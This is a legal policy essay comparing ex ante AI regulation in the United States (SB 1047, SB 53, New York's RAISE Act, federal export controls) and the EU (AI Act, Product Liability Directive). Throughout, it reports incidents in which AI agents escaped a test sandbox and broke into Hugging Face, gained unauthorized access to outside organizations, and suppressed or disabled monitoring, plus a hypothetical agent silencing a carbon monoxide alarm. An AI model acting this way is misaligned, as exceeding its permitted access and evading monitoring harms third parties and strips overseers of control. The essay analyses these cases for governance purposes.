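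This would protect against extinction only to the extent that large disasters and extinction have the same causes, an overlap that Weil's damages formula is also meant to measure. An insurer worried about another incident like the one involving Hugging Face would insist that agents stay inside their test environment, and the same precaution might stop a far more dangerous system from escaping. The insurer would have less reason to check whether a model was behaving well only until it was powerful enough to take control, since that failure might produce no claims.

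The cyber insurance market also gives reason to doubt that insurers would examine AI developers thoroughly. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have financed more attacks. If developers had to buy insurance and could choose among several insurers, they would have reason to choose the least demanding. A single mutual insurer would avoid that competition, but its members would be the developers it was supposed to examine. Lawmakers could instead give a public agency the power to examine models and refuse permission. The agency could consider the risk of extinction, even though no one would ever file a claim for it.

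## Duties before harm in the United States: from California's SB 1047 to federal control of model releases

No American statute expressly lets a public agency examine an AI model and refuse permission to release it. California's legislature came close in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill that would have forbidden the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. In June 2026 the federal government used its existing power over exports to keep two models off the market for almost three weeks.

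### A breach instead of an injury

Ex ante regulation of AI works like traffic law. The police can fine a driver who runs a red light at an empty crossroads, though nobody can sue him, because running the light is itself an offense. Likewise, if a statute requires developers to publish a safety plan by a certain date, one that misses the deadline breaks the law even if its models never harm anyone. Officials need to prove only that it missed the deadline, not how likely a catastrophe was.

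This avoids most of the obstacles that the Denver resident faced. A state that enforces its own statute in its own courts does not need to show an injury. The penalty depends on the violation instead of the size of the disaster, so the developer can pay it, and a court can impose it before a disaster that could leave no working courts. The judge's task is also easier than in Florida's nuisance suit, where the court has to decide what safeguards OpenAI should have. But legislators have to write the duties in advance, for a technology that changes quickly and that few of them understand.

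### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

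Before training began, SB 1047 would have required a developer to protect the model from theft, be able to shut down the training run and every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If the risk of such a harm was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training and testing. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

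California's attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked for an injunction. If a developer had started training a model without a way to shut it down, a judge could have ordered the developer to stop, even if nobody had been hurt.

The largest penalties were closer to tort law, because they applied only if a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, that would be up to $100 million the first time and $300 million after that.

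SB 1047 borrowed its main standard, reasonable care, from negligence law. A judge would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with rivals' protocols. Goldberg and Zipursky say that negligence law contains no duty to avoid creating risks, but SB 1047 would have created one for frontier developers and let the state enforce it. The bill did not say how large a risk was unreasonable, so a developer could not have been certain before a release that it was obeying the law. Negligence law leaves people with the same uncertainty, but a court normally resolves it after an accident, when it knows more about what went wrong.

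Eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill, an unusual step for federal politicians (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Cheaper models may also be dangerous, but that is a reason to cover them too rather than to exempt the expensive ones. The law that Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

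### What SB 53 requires

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), also by Wiener, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of three things:

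- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Human extinction would exceed the threshold, but the law sets no minimum probability of disaster for a risk to count as "material".

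The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about the results, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. It may not make false or misleading statements about any of this. The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger.

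| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of an unreasonably dangerous model | Forbidden | Not forbidden, unless the developer's own framework rules it out |
| Ability to shut models down | Required before training | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
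| Highest civil penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Court order to stop | Available for any violation | Not mentioned for developers' safety duties |

The attorney general enforces the safety duties in both. They differ mainly in who sets the standard. Under SB 1047, a judge would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care, while under SB 53 the developer writes its own rules and breaks the law if it does not follow them. According to an analysis of an earlier draft for the California State Assembly, the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for the plans.

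The attorney general may still be able to get an injunction through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid a business practice that violates another statute. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. The advocacy groups in San Francisco could try the same argument against a developer that ignored its own framework. The developer would reply that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general, since only he can collect the penalties.

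### A break-in that OpenAI did not have to report

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. But Pho reported that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. Three of them require that harm has already occurred. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has materialized. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The legislature thus reintroduced tort law's injury requirement in a law meant to work before anyone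 is injured.

The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behavior. KQED treated the July test as exempt, which is debatable because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not an escape. Even without the exemption, the incident may not qualify, because the models got out through a software flaw, which is not obviously deception.

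SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. It defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own or technical controls failed. Both happened in July. OpenAI could have argued that breaking into a software platform did not make mass casualties more likely, but it would have had to take that position within 72 hours and risk a lawsuit if it was wrong. Wiener told KQED soon after the break-in that he still considered SB 53 a strong law, but by September he was saying that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

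A later discovery fits SB 53 better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Because this happened during actual use and not in a test, it might be an incident of the fourth kind. The public can't tell whether OpenAI reported it to the state as such, because these reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in January 2027.

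No penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December 2026. In February a watchdog group made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". In late September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in his investigation of the Hugging Face break-in (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

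Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Boone described claims of public nuisance and deception, but none under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

So the first state with a frontier AI law turned to an old tort after the law's first serious test. That makes sense, because SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and there may have been no violation, while a nuisance suit can end in an injunction. Bonta also has a stronger case than someone who only fears a catastrophe, because a third party has already suffered a break-in. The California Attorney General's Office argued in its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect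 itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". A hospital that had to replace vulnerable equipment could make the same argument, but would have much more trouble getting a court to accept the expense as an injury.

The break-in also revived parts of SB 1047. In August OpenAI itself asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Fortune, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*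 (2026) announced the next steps toward mandatory safety standards.

### Plans that developers write for themselves

SB 53 partly answers Shavell's point that a regulator who knows less than the firm will demand the wrong precautions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 lets developers, who have most of the expertise, choose the precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those choices. According to the report, this evidence should help lawmakers write better rules later.

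The weakness is that a developer can choose to promise little. A company that doesn't pause at a certain danger level breaks the law only if it had committed to doing so. A developer can also withdraw a promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. KQED cited a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in some circumstances.

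Someone also has to notice when a developer breaks its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The Hugging Face case supports that prediction, since the victim found the intrusion and disclosed it first. An annual audit like the one SB 1047 required would have given the state another source of information, though a yearly auditor could easily miss an escape that lasts only a weekend.

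Disclosure alone does not make a model safer. If a developer publishes an honest assessment that its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic, and its framework allows the release, SB 53 gives no official the power to stop it. An insurer could still respond to the assessment by raising the developer's premium, and a family bereaved by the pandemic could use it to prove that the developer had foreseen the danger. If the developer had broken its framework, the family could also cite that as good evidence of carelessness. SB 53 therefore strengthens tort law, but mostly for suits after the harm.

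The fines are too small to change a developer's calculations much. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every ten or eleven minutes. In the earlier example, a developer declined a $200 million precaution because its expected liability was only $50 million a year. Even a guaranteed $1 million fine on top of that would not change its decision. SB 1047's penalties might have, but the bill's provision for injunctions was more important, because a company cannot just pay and carry on when a court orders it to stop.

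### New York's law and an offer of immunity

New York has followed California closely. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill that would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it.

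She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

New York's amended RAISE Act is stricter than California's SB 53 in two ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so it could respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

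Other bills would protect developers from lawsuits if they comply. Illinois SB 3444, introduced in 2026, proposed to shield a frontier developer from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The shield would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The frontier AI law that Illinois has enacted centers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

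Immunity would be a stronger incentive to publish than a $1 million fine. The developer in the earlier example could eliminate most of its $50 million in expected yearly liability by putting documents on its website. But publishing its precautions would earn it immunity even if they were inadequate. A merely careless developer would owe nothing after a disaster that harmed many people but left the courts working, which is where tort law could do the most good.

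The Price-Anderson Act caps liability, but it at least gives victims of a serious reactor accident a large fund and spares them from proving fault. Under SB 3444, victims would have given up their negligence claims in exchange for a published report. The Ohio bill is less drastic because it would presume a developer not liable only after an outsider has checked its system. SB 53 and SB 1047, by contrast, left victims' existing rights alone.

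### Two models withdrawn in June

Until 2026, the Trump administration mostly removed federal duties. Within hours of returning to office, Trump rescinded a Biden-era order that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*).

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its unreleased model was capable enough to be covered. The developer of a covered model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

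Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. A company that cannot check every customer's nationality may have to cut off everyone to comply. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

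On June 26, without waiting for such an order, OpenAI confirmed that it would release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations vetted by the government. It said this should not become the long-term default, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the government had created a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had said much the same in June.

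The Commerce Department could act without an injury, a breach of duty or a judge's approval. Florida, by contrast, asked for its injunction in September and had no reported ruling more than two months later. The federal government can also control a model's release nationwide, whereas a county judge in Florida may struggle to reach a training run in California. Federal control of releases is the only method tried so far that has forced a developer to take a frontier model off the market.

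The same freedom makes the system hard to trust. The test is classified, and the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers therefore can't know what would make a model acceptable or whether they will be treated the same as their rivals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had resisted some military uses of its models. Outsiders can't confirm this or rule it out because the administration's reasons are unpublished.

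The 2018 export control statute exempts the Commerce Department from the usual duty to seek public comment on its rules and from most ordinary judicial review. A company could still claim that an order violated the Constitution, but that is harder than showing that an official ignored the evidence. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as part of a wider pattern of governing by executive discretion. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, licenses reactors under published rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

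Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer, so the dispute is largely about how the government should do it. The administration could publish the procedure, deadlines and grounds for refusal, and let a judge with a security clearance review the rest. Publishing the standards in full might help attackers if it revealed which hacking skills the government fears most.

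The federal system also leaves a gap, because it controls who may use a model after release but not what a developer does with it beforehand. Restricting customers' access does not stop a model from escaping while the developer is testing it. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July included GPT-5.6 Sol, from the series whose release the government had restricted weeks earlier, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The government's test also covers only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control.

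### Could Washington stop the states?

In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot by itself override, or "preempt", a state law. That takes a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized. Congress had passed no statute overriding the state frontier laws by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force.

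The June order gives developers little help against the states. A company that argued that federal clearance should free its model from state interference would be relying on a framework that the administration calls voluntary, under an order that says it creates no license. The argument would be stronger if the government more openly admitted to licensing models, but the company would still need to show that Congress had authorized the licensing.

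SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (The Star, 2026) reports that Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive power over AI, citing its past gridlock.

His concern is reasonable, because a weak federal law could leave people less protected than no federal law. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, California could not adopt the mandatory standards that Newsom announced in November. Depending on its wording, the ban might also end the nuisance suits that Florida and California have brought against OpenAI.

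## Two European laws: product liability for harm done and the AI Act for risk

In 2024 the European Union adopted the Product Liability Directive, which determines when manufacturers must compensate people injured by defective products. The same year it adopted the AI Act, which imposes duties on AI developers to address risks that have not yet injured anyone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties that apply to the most capable models. The Commission had also proposed a law on negligence involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

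### Software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires each of the 27 member states to pass its own law to the same effect by December 9, 2026, and covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that does not mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers any. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Under it, OpenAI could not tell a European court, as it has told an American one, that ChatGPT is not a product. It might still argue that the chatbot's answers are only information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

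Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

The directive also makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a judge can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The judge must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

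Suppose an AI agent that runs a family's home silences a carbon monoxide alarm, and a child dies. The parents could never explain what in the model led it to do that. But under the directive, they could win by showing that a defect in the agent likely caused the death, unless the developer proved otherwise.

But someone must have suffered damage, which means death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, or the loss of property or data not used for work. A person who developed an anxiety disorder from fear of extinction might meet that requirement, unlike Buckley, who suffered only distress. They would still have to trace the disorder to a defect in a product on the market, and they probably fear a model that no one has built yet.

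European judges have come closer than most American ones to treating a risk as an injury. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from groups of devices that might fail. Surgeons had replaced some of them, and health insurers wanted the manufacturer to pay. The court held that a device could be defective because it belonged to a risky group, even if nobody had shown that that one was faulty, and that the manufacturer was liable for an operation needed to replace it. A patient with an AI-controlled implant could rely on that ruling, but a hospital that replaced its network equipment for fear of an AI attack could not, because only individuals can claim under the EU's product liability directive.

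### The law the Commission dropped

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped businesses as well as individuals. It dealt with fault-based claims, which fall under each member state's own law and can cover losses, such as discrimination, that the product directive leaves out.

It is hard to prove that a developer's fault affected what an AI system did. A claimant may be able to prove that a developer skipped a required test, but not that the test would have changed the system's behavior. Under the proposal, a judge could have presumed that connection if the developer had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, the breach had probably influenced the system's output, and the output had caused the damage. The proposal defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law" (quoted in Kierans and colleagues),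 so breaking the AI Act could have counted as fault. Judges could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Some governments and companies thought the other two laws were enough, and the Commission was trying to cut regulation to make European companies more competitive. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later told the European Parliament that a directive would have left member states with differing rules anyway. Axel Voss, the member guiding the proposal through the Parliament, objected that dropping it would leave people with legal uncertainty.

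Voss had a good point about ordinary AI injuries, since businesses and victims of discrimination now depend on 27 national laws. The withdrawal made little difference for a catastrophe that has not happened, because the proposal also required damage.

### Duties that begin with computing power

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies throughout the EU without national implementing laws. It distinguishes "high-risk" systems, which it mostly defines by their use, from general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines by their capabilities. In an example from Kierans and colleagues, software that evaluates job candidates is high-risk, but the underlying model may pose a systemic risk while still in training.

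A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to have systemic risk, as the European Commission (2025) explained in its guidelines. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. The Commission can add other models to the category, for example because of their capabilities or number of users. Systemic risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

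Article 55 of the Act also requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The systemic risks include those that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

A developer that never tests its model for dangerous abilities breaks the first duty even if the model turns out to be harmless. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A regulator can therefore take an unlikely catastrophe seriously because of its severity, as Germany's constitutional court was willing to do in the collider case.

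Of the AI Act's duties, only the duty to report serious incidents comes close to requiring a victim. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 contains further provisions, including a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

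Developers don't have to sign the code, but those that do can rely on it to show they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it, so developers have less freedom than under SB 53, where each one writes its own framework. Signatories still set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, although Meta refused when the code came out.

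### Requests backed by fines

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. A recent amendment did not postpone these powers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment, in force since July, delayed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 or 2028 but expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

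In September a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The European Commission's text of *Article 93* is a little weaker and only lets the Commission "request" that a developer do these things. It can request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". That test is easier to meet than the one in the Illinois landfill case, where the villagers had to show that harm was highly probable.

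Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, gives misleading information or denies access to a model. The Commission must first let the developer respond to its findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Developers have far less protection against the American export orders.

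For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the highest fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The developer in the earlier example declined a $200 million precaution because it would save only $50 million a year in expected liability. If that developer had $50 billion in revenue and faced more than a 10 percent chance of the full fine each year for going without the precaution, it would save money by taking it.

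### The first test

On August 24 the AI Office used its new powers for the first time, formally asking companies that offer general-purpose AI (GPAI) models for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission contacted more than 30 companies in all, some of them about copyright.

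OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen said that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The office also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

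A developer can be fined for ignoring such a request or answering it misleadingly. The AI Office can therefore get internal information without first persuading a judge that a catastrophe is likely, something the opponents of the Large Hadron Collider never managed to do.

Virkkunen gave the executives' warnings of extinction less weight than American plaintiffs did. She told reporters that the warnings might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

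In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

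### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish either company, because both incidents happened during tests. The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The relevant market is the EU market, so a model that only Americans can use has not reached it.

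The Commission could answer that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the test involved Hugging Face's actual computers. But OpenAI meant its test to stay in a closed environment, and it would be odd if an accident turned a laboratory test into a real-world one. The Commission could also cite Article 55, which mentions risks from a model's "development". The companies would reply that this means dangers that begin in development and remain in the model after release.

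A better argument is that the exclusion may not cover every model involved. The models that broke into Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol, from a series that OpenAI had begun releasing to a few organizations before the break-in. If any of those organizations could use Sol in the EU by then, OpenAI was testing a model already on the European market, and the exclusion would not apply to it. Cornelißen reports that the Commission has declined to say which versions were available in the EU. The exclusion seems to apply to the more capable model, which OpenAI had not released.

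The Commission could also wait until such a model reaches Europe. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that developers must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market. If a model escaped during testing and its developer then released it in Europe without fixing the cause, the escape would be strong evidence that the developer had assessed the risk badly. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory is most convincing when the developer later sells the model.

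Both companies had disclosed their incidents by July 31, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine them. The duties already applied, but the companies could also argue in their defense that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before August 2.

Internal use raises a similar problem. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model built into its developer's own system can count as being on the market once that system is in service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer might therefore have to comply if it used such a model in its Paris office, but probably not if it used the model only in San Francisco.

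### How the two laws work together

Ramakrishnan objected that liability gives a developer a reason not to investigate a danger. In Europe, a developer that avoids investigating breaks the AI Act. If it does investigate, its findings can help an injured person with a claim under the Product Liability Directive, because a judge can order the developer to disclose them.

These findings could also defeat one of the developer's best defenses. Under the directive, a manufacturer is normally not liable if the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. AI developers will probably use this defense often, since nobody can fully predict what their models will do. But it would fail if the developer's own risk assessment had described the danger. Member states may also abolish the defense, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 directive.

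A judge might presume that a product is defective because its developer broke the AI Act. A developer would argue that Article 55 protects the EU as a whole from large-scale risks and is not a product safety rule for individuals. No court has decided this question. The safety rules for high-risk systems fit the presumption better, but the July amendment delayed many of them. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure now start on December 2, 2027. Someone injured before then could not rely on a breach of those rules.

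The directive also provides compensation, which the AI Act does not. If a model helped a terrorist cause an epidemic, a fine under the AI Act would go to public budgets, but the victims' families could sue the developer under the directive. They would have to show that giving such help was a defect in the model. If that defect contributed to the harm, the terrorist's part in the attack would not reduce what the developer owed them. The new directive also ends member states' power to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from one defect.

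Even without a cap on liability, the families could go uncompensated if the developer went bankrupt, because neither law requires developers to carry insurance. The directive also has the same gap as the AI Act for models in testing, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. If an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory and injured people, the developer might owe nothing under the directive and have broken no duty under the Act. The victims would have to rely on national negligence law, without the presumptions that the AI Liability Directive would have given them.

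Enforcement before an accident depends on the AI Office, since a member of the public cannot sue a developer for damages merely for exposing them to a risk. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission, which decides what to do. Of the office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In an open letter summarized by Uuk, researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, for example about how much computing power a developer used.

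Even a well-staffed office could remove a model only from the European market. A developer would find it much harder to give up a market of 450 million people in the EU than one of 23 million in Florida, so the threat of a recall might persuade it to make a model safer everywhere. If the developer left the EU market instead, a model that escaped in California could still harm Europeans, just as it could harm Floridians.
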